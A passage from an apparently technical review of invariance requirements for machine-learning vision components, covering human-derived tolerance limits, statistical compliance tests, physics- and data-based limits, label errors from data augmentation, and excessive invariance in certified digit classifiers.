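They then sorted the pairs by visual change, divided the scale into intervals, and smoothed the results. A one-sided binomial test compared people's accuracy in each interval with their accuracy on the originals, and *L*_c is the point where accuracy drops significantly. Applying the same procedure to the share of answers people kept gives *L*_p. Anyone repeating the analysis should start from the aim of finding these significant drops, or from the published code, because the paper's formal rule is easy to misread. It selects the first interval where a probability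 is at least 0.05, but if that probability were an ordinary *p*-value, the interval would be one with no significant drop.

| Transformation | ImageNet, correctness | ImageNet, predictions | CIFAR-10, correctness | CIFAR-10, predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
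| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Colour shift (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

For brightness on ImageNet, the paper's text gives 0.8 and 0.86, but its table gives 0.87. A team that wants to adopt the brightness requirement therefore has to recompute the limits from the published data.

On ImageNet, the limit for people's accuracy ranges from a visual change score of 0.48 for colour jitter to 0.98 for blur, so the score is an imperfect measure of difficulty. It therefore cannot replace the experiment, and a limit found for one transformation is a poor guide to the limit for a different kind.

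The limits also depend on the size of the experiment, because a small sample can miss a real drop in accuracy. Suppose people are right about 95% of the originals. With 250 judgements in an interval, the test detects a drop only if the observed accuracy falls below about 92.7%. With 2,500 judgements the threshold rises to about 94.3%, so the same people looking at the same pictures would appear to tolerate less change. A team can avoid this by deciding beforehand how large a drop in human accuracy matters and then collecting enough judgements to detect it.

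### Does ResNet-50 meet the requirement?

Hu and colleagues worked through the check for ResNet-50 and Gaussian noise. They drew 200 batches of 50 photographs, added noise up to the human limit of 0.91, and compared the accuracy on the originals with the accuracy on the noisy versions. The mean drop was 0.0045, or just under half a percentage point, with a standard deviation of 0.0061. To claim compliance with 95% confidence, the upper bound on the drop must be zero or less. Here it is

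0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 ≈ 0.0145,

so the requirement is not met. Prediction-preservation fails in the same way, with a drop of 0.0011, a standard deviation of 0.0045 and an upper bound of 0.0085.

The drop measured for ResNet-50 under noise is smaller than one standard deviation, so it could be chance. The data are too weak either to show that noise makes the model worse or to rule it out. The standard deviation describes how much batches of 50 pictures differ from each other, and larger batches differ less. If the drop stayed at 0.0045 in batches of about 250, it would be large enough relative to that variation to count as evidence of a violation.

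The test is also very hard to pass. A classifier with a standard deviation of 0.0061 would have to be about one percentage point more accurate on noisy pictures than on clean ones. ResNet-50 was right on 99.53% of the clean ones, so even a perfect score on the noisy ones would not be enough unless the standard deviation also shrank. A requirement can avoid this by allowing a small drop, though someone then has to justify its size. ResNet-50, whose upper bound was 0.0145, would have passed with a permitted drop of 0.015.

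None of the 13 classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met either requirement with 95% confidence. The ImageNet models lost about half a percentage point at most, but some CIFAR-10 models lost much more. One of these, RLAT, fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed. Several ImageNet models did slightly better than their baseline on prediction-preservation. For example, one kept 99.27% of its predictions across the whole range of frost, compared with 99.0% on barely frosted pictures. Hu and colleagues take such cases as a sign that the requirement is achievable.

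They also compared their rankings with those of CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, benchmarks that apply each transformation at five preset strengths. Under JPEG compression, one classifier came second of seven on the benchmark and on correctness-preservation but last on prediction-preservation, so it was accurate but its predictions often changed. Another example, RLAT, is less convincing because the paper's text and table disagree. In the text, RLAT ranks first on the benchmark for JPEG compression and at the bottom under the new method, but in the table it ranks fifth for correctness and first for predictions.

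Both requirements average over the whole range, which can hide poor performance near the limit. Suppose 95% of the test pictures are only mildly altered and the classifier gets 99.5% of those right, but it gets only 90% right on the remaining 5%, which lie close to the limit. Its overall accuracy is still about 99.0%. A tester can find this problem by splitting the range into bands and checking each one.

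In a follow-up, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) similarly plotted accuracy against visual change for people and classifiers, with 7,718 participants, 14 transformations and 16 classes instead of two. People's accuracy fell slowly at first, then quickly after a turning point that differed between transformations. No classifier matched human accuracy over the full range. Fine-tuning on about 12,000 altered pictures helped. For frost, it raised ResNet-50's average accuracy over the whole scale from 43% to 58%.

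### Do the limits hold for other pictures?

On ImageNet people tolerated JPEG compression up to 0.94, but on CIFAR-10 only up to 0.60. CIFAR-10 pictures are small and already look blurred, so they have less detail to lose. For contrast changes, the limit up to which people kept their answers was instead higher on CIFAR-10, at 0.86 compared with 0.28 on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues accept this variation and consider a limit valid only for one task, one transformation and one kind of picture, such as road scenes from the same region taken with similar cameras.

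Their evidence that a limit carries over to new pictures of the same kind is fairly weak. They recomputed the human curves from two random subsets, each with 60% of the pictures, and found no significant difference from the curves for the full set. But the full set includes both subsets, so the curves were likely to agree closely anyway.

A new kind of picture therefore needs a new experiment, and several research teams have tried to reduce the work this takes. Shen and colleagues found that people react almost identically to four kinds of noise, and also to five kinds of blur, so data on one member of each group can be used for the others. To find such groups, they suggest showing people altered pictures and asking whether the same transformation produced them. They estimate that this takes about 5 minutes, compared with 5.55 hours for the full experiment.

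*DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to object detection by splitting detection into two tasks, finding an object and naming it. Because a detector's precision is the product of its precision on the two tasks, a component that meets the requirements for both also meets the requirement for detection. Reusing answers between tasks can cut the time for the human experiments by 33%. When the tasks have different limits, the requirement for detection uses the smallest limit, according to the online supplement *Reliability Requirements*.

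*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) uses a classifier to predict, from image-comparison scores, whether an altered picture is still a legitimate version of the original. People label only the pairs the classifier is unsure about, and it is retrained on their labels.

Collecting too few judgements, however, makes the result useless. For *DILLEMA*, crowd workers checked whether generated driving scenes had kept their pedestrians. The reported rate of 84.6% comes from only 13 usable answers, 11 of them positive, so the true rate could be from about 55% to 98%.

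Even within one kind of picture, a single score can mislead. *TestifAI* (2026) describes a testing tool that can exclude altered pictures whose realism score is too poor. Among pictures with equal scores, people could identify some but not others. The tool doesn't use VIF to measure realism, but the problem probably affects scores for visual change too. For example, two frosted pictures can both score 0.8 even though the frost covers the car in one and the sky in the other.

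### Is a fifth of a second a fair look?

Hu and colleagues gave participants 200 milliseconds per picture to make a fair comparison with a network, which processes a picture once and quickly. For easy pictures, the short time lowers performance only slightly. In an online experiment for *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), people who saw a picture for 100 milliseconds did about 92% as well as those who had two seconds.

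Hard pictures, which determine where the limit lies, are different because people recognise them better with more time. *What takes the brain so long* (2020) used image fragments that are only just recognisable. Recognition kept improving with viewing time, and people with unlimited time did better than those with two seconds. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), people could very easily name objects seen from odd angles when they had unlimited time, and they took two seconds on average.

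The short viewing time probably makes the limits too low and the requirement too lenient. A driver approaching a frosted sign can look at it for several seconds, and a system that replaces the driver should be able to read whatever the driver could have read in that time. Fairness to the network matters when researchers compare human and machine vision, but for a requirement it matters more whether the picture still contains the right answer, and people can judge that better when they have plenty of time.

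Crowd workers can judge whether a picture shows a car, but judging whether a dimmed chest X-ray still shows a collapsed lung requires a radiologist. The procedure stays the same but becomes more expensive. Five thousand judgements at ten seconds each take almost 14 hours of a radiologist's time for a single transformation.

### When people are the wrong standard

Some components have to do better than people. Drivers often fail to see pedestrians in dark clothes at night, and a braking system that fails in the same conditions would meet a human-based requirement and still hit them. Machines can sometimes outperform people. In Shen and colleagues' study, the three best classifiers beat average human accuracy under Gaussian noise when visual change exceeded 0.85. Hu and colleagues say the human-tolerated range is a minimum, and their method allows a team to require tolerance beyond it.

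Beyond that range, people can no longer supply the right answer, but it is often available from another source. If a tester adds noise to a photograph of a car, the tester still knows that the scene contained a car. At night, a laser scanner or a second camera with a lamp can establish whether somebody was on the road. A team that sets a range this way should check that the picture still contains enough information for an answer. Otherwise the requirement rewards a component for guessing "car" from pure noise.

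A component may also use a sensor that people lack, such as radar. Its designers can show the signal to trained operators, but they learned to read it from displays and may miss patterns that a network can use. The designers then have to base the limit on the physics of the sensor, such as the distance at which an echo can no longer be distinguished from background noise.

Human limits can also differ in kind from a network's, even for ordinary colour pictures. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) compares more than 50 pretrained image networks with people on the smallest colour difference each can detect. The best network scored below 0.25 on a measure of overlap where 1 is a perfect match. The comparison covers only just-noticeable differences, so it doesn't show how large a colour shift a network can tolerate. It does suggest that training on large collections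 of pictures doesn't by itself give networks human colour limits, and that developers have to test for them.

Hu, Di Sandro and colleagues (2025), in *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components*, extended an established process for making safety arguments about learned components. They want performance to stay "reasonably unaffected" by changes such as frost or dimmer light. This wording also allows limits that aren't based on human vision.

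### Limits from physics

Designers can often use physics to predict how strong a change will get. In fog, for example, the contrast between a distant object and its background decays exponentially with distance, and meteorologists define visibility as roughly the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left. If a traffic-sign recogniser must read signs 50 metres away in fog with a visibility of 100 metres, the signs keep the square root of 0.05, or about 22%, of their clear-weather contrast, so the requirement should cover contrast reductions down to that level. At a visibility of 25 metres, the same signs would keep only 0.25% of their contrast, and the sensible response is for the vehicle to slow down and read them from closer.

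The calculation gives a range in contrast, and the same loss of contrast produces different visual-change scores on different pictures. To compare the physical range with a human limit, an engineer has to apply the fog to a sample of real frames and compute the score for each.

Physics can also determine how many errors are tolerable. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software loses the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and a physics calculation shows that five more lead to a crash. A requirement for this car can therefore allow a few isolated misses, but not 14 in a row.

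Some input changes, such as fog, last for many frames, so a detector that misses one frame is likely to miss the next as well. If a detector missed half of all frames in fog and the misses were independent, the chance of missing 14 given frames in a row would be about 1 in 16,000. Because the misses are correlated, such runs are more likely than that. Testers therefore have to apply the same fog to a whole sequence and measure the longest run of misses. The largest tolerable change is the densest fog at which that run stays short enough.

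### Limits from operating data

Recordings from the site show how strong a change gets in practice, including effects that the formulas leave out, such as a dirty lens. For the car-park camera, a team could compare a year of frames with a reference frame from full daylight and find the darkening factor that only one frame in a thousand falls below. One in a thousand is a judgement about risk, and the team has to justify it separately. If the frames below that factor all come from the week when a lamp was broken, the team also has to decide whether the operational domain includes broken lamps.

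Logs rarely contain enough extreme cases to test a component, so testers usually simulate them. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) checks this practice for networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Average performance on simulated corruptions correlated strongly with performance on real ones, but in some important cases the simulation missed real effects. The correlation also shows only that networks that do well on simulated corruptions tend to do well on real ones, so the team still has to calibrate the simulator against recorded frames to find which setting matches the fog on a given road.

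Operating data and physics show which changes occur, and people's judgments show how large a change can get before the right answer can no longer be read from the picture. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the camera's frames darken to a brightness factor of 0.15, that people can find a vehicle down to 0.25, and that the current component works down to 0.3. The requirement should then go down to 0.25, and the team has to improve the component to meet it. Between 0.25 and 0.15, a stricter requirement will not help much because the vehicle is hard to find in the picture, so the operator needs a better lamp or camera, or an attendant. If the team set the requirement at 0.3 because the component already meets it, the component would pass every test, but the team would learn nothing about how it performs on darker evenings.

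## What happens when an augmentation changes the right answer?

The range of changes in an invariance requirement matters for training as well as testing. If data augmentation goes beyond that range but keeps the original labels, some copies will be mislabelled, and the component will learn the wrong answers from them. These errors do more harm than the same number of random labelling errors because they are consistent and often concentrated in a few classes.

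### How many labels go wrong

Suppose the training program alters each example with probability *p*, and the alteration changes the right answer for a share *q* of examples. If the program picks examples without regard to their content, the share of wrong labels is *p* × *q*.

Suppose a warehouse trains a component to sort photographs of returned goods into "left shoe", "right shoe" and "other". Of 1,000 photographs, 30 show a left shoe, 20 a right shoe and 950 something else. The mirror image of a left shoe is a right shoe, so a left-right flip changes the right answer for 5% of the photographs. If the training program flips half of all photographs and keeps their labels, about 25 of the 50 shoe photographs will have the wrong label, which is 2.5% of all labels.

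| What the picture now shows | Label "left shoe" | Label "right shoe" |
|---|---|---|
| A left shoe | 15 | 10 |
| A right shoe | 15 | 10 |

The two rows are identical, so the network cannot learn from the picture which label to expect. It does best by predicting "left shoe" for every shoe, because left shoes were more common. On unaltered photographs it would mislabel all 20 right shoes and still be 98% accurate. If the 25 wrong labels had been spread randomly across the photographs, only about one right shoe in 40 would have a wrong label, and the network could still learn to tell left shoes from right.

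Flipping less often reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. With *p* = 0.2, 16 of the 22 pictures that show a right shoe have the correct label, so the network classifies right shoes correctly, but with a confidence of about 73%. Above *p* = 0.4, it again classifies every right shoe as a left one.

Many transformations also vary in strength, and a label may stay correct only under the weaker ones. Suppose a program applies a transformation with probability *p*, and let *s*ₖ be the share of randomly drawn strengths that change the right answer for class *k*. The rate of wrong labels in that class is *p* × *s*ₖ, and the overall rate is the average over classes, weighted by their frequency. For example, if a program turns every digit by a random angle, and a 6 counts as a 9 beyond 90°, about half of the 6s get a wrong label and none of the 7s do. Training programs usually draw new angles on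 every pass through the data, so developers cannot fix the problem by cleaning the stored examples once.

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, proved a general version of this for images, sound and any other signal. Write *t*_α for a transformation of strength α, *y* for the original label and E_α for the average over strengths. Summing over the training examples, they show that

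if Σ E_α‖*y* − *f\**(*t*_α(*x*))‖² > 0 and Σ E_α‖*y* − *f*(*t*_α(*x*))‖² = 0, then *f* ≠ *f\**.

The first condition means that some altered copies have a right answer that differs from their label. The second means that the network reproduces the original label on every copy. The network must therefore be wrong on those copies, and more data augmented in the same way will not help.

According to the theorem, the errors occur on the altered copies, so they affect the component in use only if it receives similar inputs. A flipped left shoe looks exactly like an ordinary right shoe, so a network trained to label it "left" may mislabel real right shoes. If a program crops a photograph of a cat until only blank wall remains, the network may learn to answer "cat" for blank walls, but this does no harm if it never receives photographs of blank walls.

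### The SIGMA audit

Researchers seldom measure how often an augmentation goes wrong in a real data set, but *SIGMA* (Zhuang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did so for a network that finds the edited parts of a picture. The network receives the original picture, the edited version and the instruction for the edit, such as "remove the cup on the left", and returns a mask of the changed pixels. During training, the program flipped both pictures and the mask from left to right in half of the examples, but did not change the instruction. After a flip, the cup was on the right but the instruction still contained the word "left".

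Zhuang and colleagues found side-specific expressions in 5.728% of the examples in the four collections of edited pictures that they used. With a flip probability of 50%, the rate of mismatched examples is 0.05728 × 0.5, or 2.864%. The labels in these examples are still correct, because the mask marks the correct pixels, but the expression no longer matches the flipped picture, and the network learns that the words "left" and "right" are unreliable. These percentages exclude a separate collection used in the first stage of training.

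They then retrained the network without flipping the examples that name a side. They scored both versions against masks that two annotators had drawn for 3,000 picture pairs, half from AnyEdit and half from CrispEdit-2M. The F1 score, which for masks is the same as the Dice score, rose from 77.35 to 78.66 out of 100 on AnyEdit and from 72.05 to 72.62 on CrispEdit-2M. It rose for 10 of 11 types of edit in AnyEdit and 4 of 5 in CrispEdit-2M. The exception in both was background changes, where it fell by 0.79 and 0.44 points.

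Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the correction removed a genuine mismatch. That is plausible, but the gain is surprisingly large for so few examples. If side-specific instructions are equally rare in the annotated pairs, and only they improved, their F1 score must have risen by about 23 points on AnyEdit and 10 on CrispEdit-2M. The network may instead have learned to rely more on instructions in general. The gain could also be due to chance, since the comparison gives one score per version and no variation between random seeds. A separate score for the instructions that name a side would help settle the question.

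### Classes that lose accuracy

Few developers check each class for such effects, because augmentation usually raises average accuracy. Balestriero and colleagues measured the accuracy of individual classes under random cropping, which cuts a random piece out of a photograph, enlarges it to full size and keeps the label. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and lowered the smallest allowed piece from 100% of the picture to 8%, averaging 20 networks at each setting. Average accuracy rose as the minimum shrank, but accuracy fell from 62% to 40% on "academic gown" and from 68% to 46% on "barn spider".

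A team that downloads a pretrained network can inherit the harm from an augmentation used to train it, even if the team doesn't use that augmentation itself. Balestriero and colleagues froze networks trained on ImageNet and added a simple classifier, trained without cropping, for iNaturalist, a collection of 10,000 classes of plants, animals and other organisms. Random cropping during the ImageNet training lowered accuracy on one iNaturalist class from 70% to 30%.

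They also tested each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and, for 45 of them, rejected the hypothesis that cropping had helped at 95% confidence. This count is weak evidence by itself, because up to 50 of 1,000 such tests can come out that way by chance. The large drops in single classes, averaged over 20 networks, are more convincing.

A drop in one class doesn't prove that the augmentation changed its labels. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's parameters small, doesn't change the pictures, yet 30.3% of classes showed no gain from it in the same test. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, found a similar effect with adversarial training, which adds copies with tiny pixel changes chosen to make the network fail. Such changes rarely alter what a person sees, but the average error on ordinary ImageNet pictures rose from 20.87% to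 32.17%, and the standard deviation of the error across classes rose from 15.65 to 17.78 points. When they also gave the network labels for the transformations, the average error fell to 26.69% and the standard deviation to 16.76 points.

Part of the loss that Balestriero and colleagues measured came from the test labels. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, although many photographs show several objects or fit several names. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, repeated the cropping experiment and scored the networks with a newer set of labels that accepts every plausible answer. On the 50 classes that had lost the most accuracy, the average drop shrank from 5 points to 1, and the number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37. For "barn spider", the strongest cropping gave the best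 accuracy.

Strong cropping often changes which of two acceptable answers a network gives. For example, ImageNet has separate classes called "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and in the newer labels 87% of the pictures with one of these names also have the other. Kirichenko and colleagues classify about 16% of the confusions in the most affected classes as ambiguous in this way. Another 21% involve objects that appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard, and 53% involve similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok. The remaining 10% are the most worrying because they involve unrelated objects, as when a network mistakes a bath towel for a pillow.

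In many of these cases, cropping makes pictures of one class look like pictures of another. A small piece of a photograph labelled "car" may show only a wheel, so the network learns to answer "car" for wheels, and accuracy on the class "wheel" falls. Unlike in the warehouse example, the answer changes in one direction only, since no crop of a wheel shows a whole car. Cropping can therefore lower accuracy on one class by spoiling the pictures of another. Rare classes are also vulnerable, as the right shoes were. Of the 104 ImageNet classes with fewer training pictures than the rest, 21% were among the most affected.

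### Wrong labels that were there before

Real data sets contain labelling errors before anyone augments them. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, calculated how large a share of wrong labels, η, training can tolerate. Without augmentation the condition is

η < ε / (σΔ_y),

and with augmentation it becomes

η < (ε − σΔ_x) / (σΔ_y).

Here ε is the error the developer accepts, and σ limits how steeply the training penalty can change. Δ_y is the average distance between the given and correct labels, and Δ_x is the average distance between an input and its altered copy. If ε = 0.1 and both σ and Δ_y equal 1, training tolerates up to 10% wrong labels. If augmentation also moves the inputs by 0.04 on average, the limit falls to 6%.

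The result covers errors already in the data. Wrong labels that the augmentation creates would presumably add to η, so a developer can tolerate fewer of them than the formula suggests. The formula also cannot identify transformations that change the label, because Δ_x measures only how far an input moves. A flip can change the pixels of a cat photograph as much as those of a shoe photograph, but it changes the right answer only for the shoe.

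Zheng and Teng say that augmentation decreases stability and generalisation, but they prove only upper limits on the error, and a higher limit means a weaker guarantee, not necessarily a worse network. Their optimisation results also assume that the penalty is convex, meaning it has no separate valleys where training can get stuck, but deep networks don't satisfy this assumption. They add that their manuscript is still under peer review and that the proofs may contain minor errors. In practice, strong cropping helps on average, giving 76.79% accuracy over all ImageNet classes in experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues, against 74.65% for mild cropping.

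### Skipping or protecting the affected examples

Leaving the affected examples unaugmented, as in the SIGMA retraining, is simple if developers can find them. For shoes, the label is enough to identify them. For instructions, developers have to search the text, and a search for "left" and "right" would wrongly include "make the colours look right" and miss "turn the dial clockwise". The unaugmented examples also stay less varied than the others, which matters more when a large share of the data is affected.

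When a change hides or crops out part of a picture, a program can instead leave the important part alone. *IPF-RDA* (2025) points out that KeepAugment, an earlier method that protects the pixels with the most influence on the network's answer, assumes its map of those pixels is accurate. The paper proposes its own way of preserving the information that distinguishes the classes. Such protection could keep enough of a car in the crop to distinguish it from a wheel, but it cannot help with flips, which remove nothing.

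### Changing the label along with the input

Balestriero and colleagues note that a transformation introduces no such bias if the label changes to match. For mirrored road signs and organs, this means swapping "left" and "right" in the label names. For a network that steers a car from camera images, it means negating the steering angle, so a right-hand bend with a correct angle of 8° becomes a left-hand bend with a correct angle of −8°.

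Forgetting the minus sign makes the car steer too little. Suppose left-hand and right-hand bends are equally common and the program flips pictures with probability *p*. A picture of a bend that needs the angle *a* then has the label *a* in a share 1 − *p* of cases and −*a* in the rest. Under squared error the network's best answer is the average,

(1 − *p*)*a* − *pa* = (1 − 2*p*)*a*.

Suppose a steering model is trained with squared error on camera images, with left and right bends equally represented, and each image is mirrored with probability *p* without reversing the sign of its steering angle. With *p* = 0.2, the model learns to turn the wheel only 60% as far as it should, and with *p* = 0.5 it steers straight ahead in every bend. If most of the test frames come from straight roads, where the correct angle is close to zero, the average error can still be small.

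Negating the steering angle doesn't always give the right label for a mirrored picture. Suppose the camera sits 20 centimetres to the left of the car's centre line. A mirrored picture then looks like a view from 20 centimetres to the right, which the real camera gets only when the car is 40 centimetres too far to the right in its lane. The car should steer left, but if it was driving straight in the original, the negated label is still zero. Mirroring also turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, so the pictures would show cars turning into the wrong lane at junctions. Any other inputs and outputs have to match the mirrored picture too. If the network also receives a route instruction such as "turn left", that has to become "turn right", but a speed label stays the same.

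Sometimes no rule gives the new label. Suppose a component flags abusive comments, and its training data mention women mostly in abuse. It might learn to flag every comment that contains the word "women". To prevent this, a developer replaces the word with one for another group of people and keeps the label. "Women are too stupid to drive" remains abusive if the new word is "teenagers". But "Women belong in the kitchen" becomes harmless if the new word is "chefs", and readers may disagree about it if the new word is "men", so someone has to read each new sentence to label it. If a tenth of all comments are abusive and a fifth of those depend on a stereotype in this way, replacing the word in half of the stereotype-dependent comments and keeping their labels mislabels only 1% of the data but 10% of the abusive comments.

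Other augmentations mix labels by a formula. Mixup blends two pictures and their labels in the same proportion, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and divides the label between the two by area. If the rectangle comes from the lawn in a photograph of a dog, the new label is partly "dog" even though the rectangle shows no dog. Amerehi and Healy note that random placement makes such labels ambiguous. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) applied Balestriero and colleagues' question to these methods and proposed a way to choose the one with the least bias between classes.

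### Different augmentation for different classes

Balestriero and colleagues tried weakening an augmentation for the classes it harms, but this failed. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the attempt and compared it with their own method, which weakens cropping for the classes that the model wrongly predicts more often as cropping gets stronger, such as "car" in the example of the car and the wheel. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

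| Cropping during training | All 1,000 classes | 50 most harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for all classes | 76.79 | 53.93 | 77.99 |
| Mild for all classes | 74.65 | 59.11 | 75.47 |
| Fixed central crop for harmed classes, strong for the rest | 76.11 | 43.02 | 77.85 |
| Weaker for 50 classes that attract wrong answers, strong for the rest | 76.68 | 56.34 | 77.75 |

Removing random cropping from the harmed classes lowered their accuracy by almost 11 points, probably because close-ups of wheels then came mainly from cropped images labeled "car". The newer method raised the harmed classes' accuracy by 2.4 points, less than half the gain from mild cropping, and lowered overall accuracy by 0.1 points. On a different type of network, ViT-S, changing the cropping for only ten classes raised the harmed classes' accuracy from 52.28% to 55.49%.

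To choose an augmentation strength for each class, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks at several strengths and counted how often the networks missed each class or wrongly predicted it. They appear to have counted these errors on the same validation images they used to measure final accuracy, so the gain may be slightly optimistic. They recommend a simpler check for any team that uses strong augmentation: train a second network with milder augmentation and compare the two networks' mistakes class by class. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) instead treats training as a two-player game, and reports that this reduced how much augmentation widened the accuracy gap between classes on five data sets.

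Per-class augmentation settings help only if the class determines whether the augmentation is harmful. In the SIGMA data, instructions that refer to a particular side can occur with many types of edit, so choosing a setting for each type would not separate them from other instructions.

### Softer labels

A developer can also keep the label but lower its confidence as the change gets stronger. Instead of "car, 100%", the label for a half-hidden car might be "car, 78%", with the rest spread over the other classes. Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, compared several ways to set this confidence. One formula lowers it by

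α = φᵏ(1 − *p*_min),

where φ is the strength of the change from 0 to 1, *k* sets how the curve bends, and *p*_min is the lowest confidence allowed. With ten classes, *k* = 2 and *p*_min = 0.1, hiding half of the picture gives α = 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, which leaves a confidence of 77.5%.

Another option is to base the label's confidence on how accurately people recognize similarly altered pictures. Siedel and colleagues found suitable studies for rotation, occlusion, noise, blur and contrast, but had to reuse the rotation results for shearing and the contrast results for brightness. Four of the 14 transformations in TrivialAugment, the random mixture that worked well on ultrasound images, had no usable human data. Different methods could give very different confidences for the same rotation.

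Softer labels raised accuracy when training used one kind of change. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 76.58% to 78.01% with random cropping, and from 75.69% to 76.21% with random erasing, which blanks out a rectangle of the image. Softer labels also allowed larger and more frequent erasures.

With all of TrivialAugment's transformations, the best version of label softening reached 80.37%, compared with 80.20% for ordinary labels, a difference within the variation between runs. When Siedel and colleagues added the transformations one at a time, the gain from softening shrank and eventually became a loss. Softening the labels only for the three transformations that had gained most did not help either. They suggest that a varied mixture already prevents the network from memorising its training pictures, so softer labels add little.

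Softer labels can also make an invariance requirement harder to meet. With softened cropping on CIFAR-100, average accuracy on pictures with blur, noise, frost and other corruptions fell from 46.10% to 43.49%. Siedel and colleagues think that very uncertain labels on strongly altered pictures may stop the network from learning to ignore the alteration.

Softening labels by the same amount for every class doesn't work well for rotated digits. For a 7 after a half turn, a softer label understates how certain the answer is. A 6 after a half turn looks like a 9, but the softened label still gives "6" at least as much confidence as "9", and gives "9" the same confidence as "2". Softening suits changes that gradually destroy information, such as erasing or heavy noise. When a transformation turns one clear answer into another, the developer has to change the label or leave the example untransformed.

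## Can a component satisfy its invariance requirement and still be wrong?

Yes, a component that always gives the same output, such as a car-park component that answers "yes" to every frame, meets every invariance requirement but is useless.

Training can produce a component that nearly satisfies its invariance requirement and is still wrong. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) describes a network that classifies objects from point clouds, or sets of points in three dimensions. Its training included a penalty for responding to changes that should not matter. The penalty fell towards zero almost at once, while accuracy stayed between 10% and 19%, which the paper calls chance level, for the first ten passes through the data. The easiest way to avoid such a penalty is to ignore the input. When the researchers instead raised the weight of the penalty gradually over the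 first ten passes, the network learned normally.

An accuracy test exposes a component that ignores everything. It is much harder to notice one that is accurate on ordinary inputs and ignores a few changes that matter. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced the name excessive invariance for this fault. Researchers had until then mostly studied the opposite fault, excessive sensitivity, in which a change that should not matter alters the output. For an input *x* and an altered version *x′*, the two faults are:

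- excessive sensitivity: *f\**(*x′*) = *f\**(*x*) but *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*)
- excessive invariance: *f\**(*x′*) ≠ *f\**(*x*) but *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*)

### A proven invariance that was false

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, gave the clearest demonstration of excessive invariance, using the handwritten digits of MNIST. Each picture has 784 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the digits are white on black. The requirement they examined is standard in research on robustness:

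*f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) whenever no pixel of *x′* differs from the same pixel of *x* by more than ε.

For a digit classifier, the invariance requirement assumes that none of the changes the classifier should ignore turns one digit into another. Authors seldom state this assumption, and nobody can prove it, because it concerns how people read digits.

With ε = 0.4, a black pixel may become a dark grey of 0.4, and a white one may fade to 0.6. Another team had published a classifier with a proof that, for 87% of the test digits, the classifier gives every picture within this limit the original's correct label.

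Tramèr and colleagues then looked for pictures within the limit that show a different digit. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched the training set for a digit of another class that looked similar after small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then moved the original's pixels towards that digit as far as ε allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and they all agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits. The researchers counted an altered digit as changed if at least 70% of the people gave it the same new label.

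| Largest change allowed per pixel | Digits changed, made by the program | Digits changed, made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

On the program's 100 pictures at ε = 0.4, the certified classifier gave the original label 96% of the time, more often than its proof guaranteed. It agreed with people on only 63% of those pictures, according to the paper's detailed results (the introduction gives 60%). On the 50 handmade pictures, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

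In the table, people changed their answer on 37% of the program's pictures and the classifier hardly ever did, so they agreed on about 63%. On the handmade pictures, people changed their answer on 88%, which leaves agreement on 12%. The proof is correct and the classifier met its requirement, but the assumption about people was false. Testing the classifier against the original labels cannot reveal this, because every unchanged answer counts as a success.

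### Why ordinary accuracy stayed high

Almost every pixel in MNIST is close to pure black or pure white. If a classifier first rounds each pixel to the nearer one, its answer on a purely black and white picture stays the same when every pixel changes by less than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the rounding also erases faint grey strokes that turn a 3 into an 8 for a human reader. This barely lowers accuracy on the test set, which contains hardly any digits drawn in grey.

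Tramèr and colleagues built a small mathematical model of this effect. The right answer is the sign of one number, *x*₁, which is always 0.5 or −0.5. A second number, *x*₂, is always 1 or −1, and in the world at large its sign might match that of *x*₁ only 50.5% of the time. But people who collect data tend to remove untidy examples, and in the cleaned data the signs might match 95% of the time. A classifier that uses only *x*₂ is then about 95% accurate on held-out data, and no change of up to 0.99 in either number can alter its answer. But changing *x*₁ by just over 0.5 reverses the right answer, so for every input, some change within that limit leaves the classifier wrong.

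### Why a simple distance cannot match human judgement

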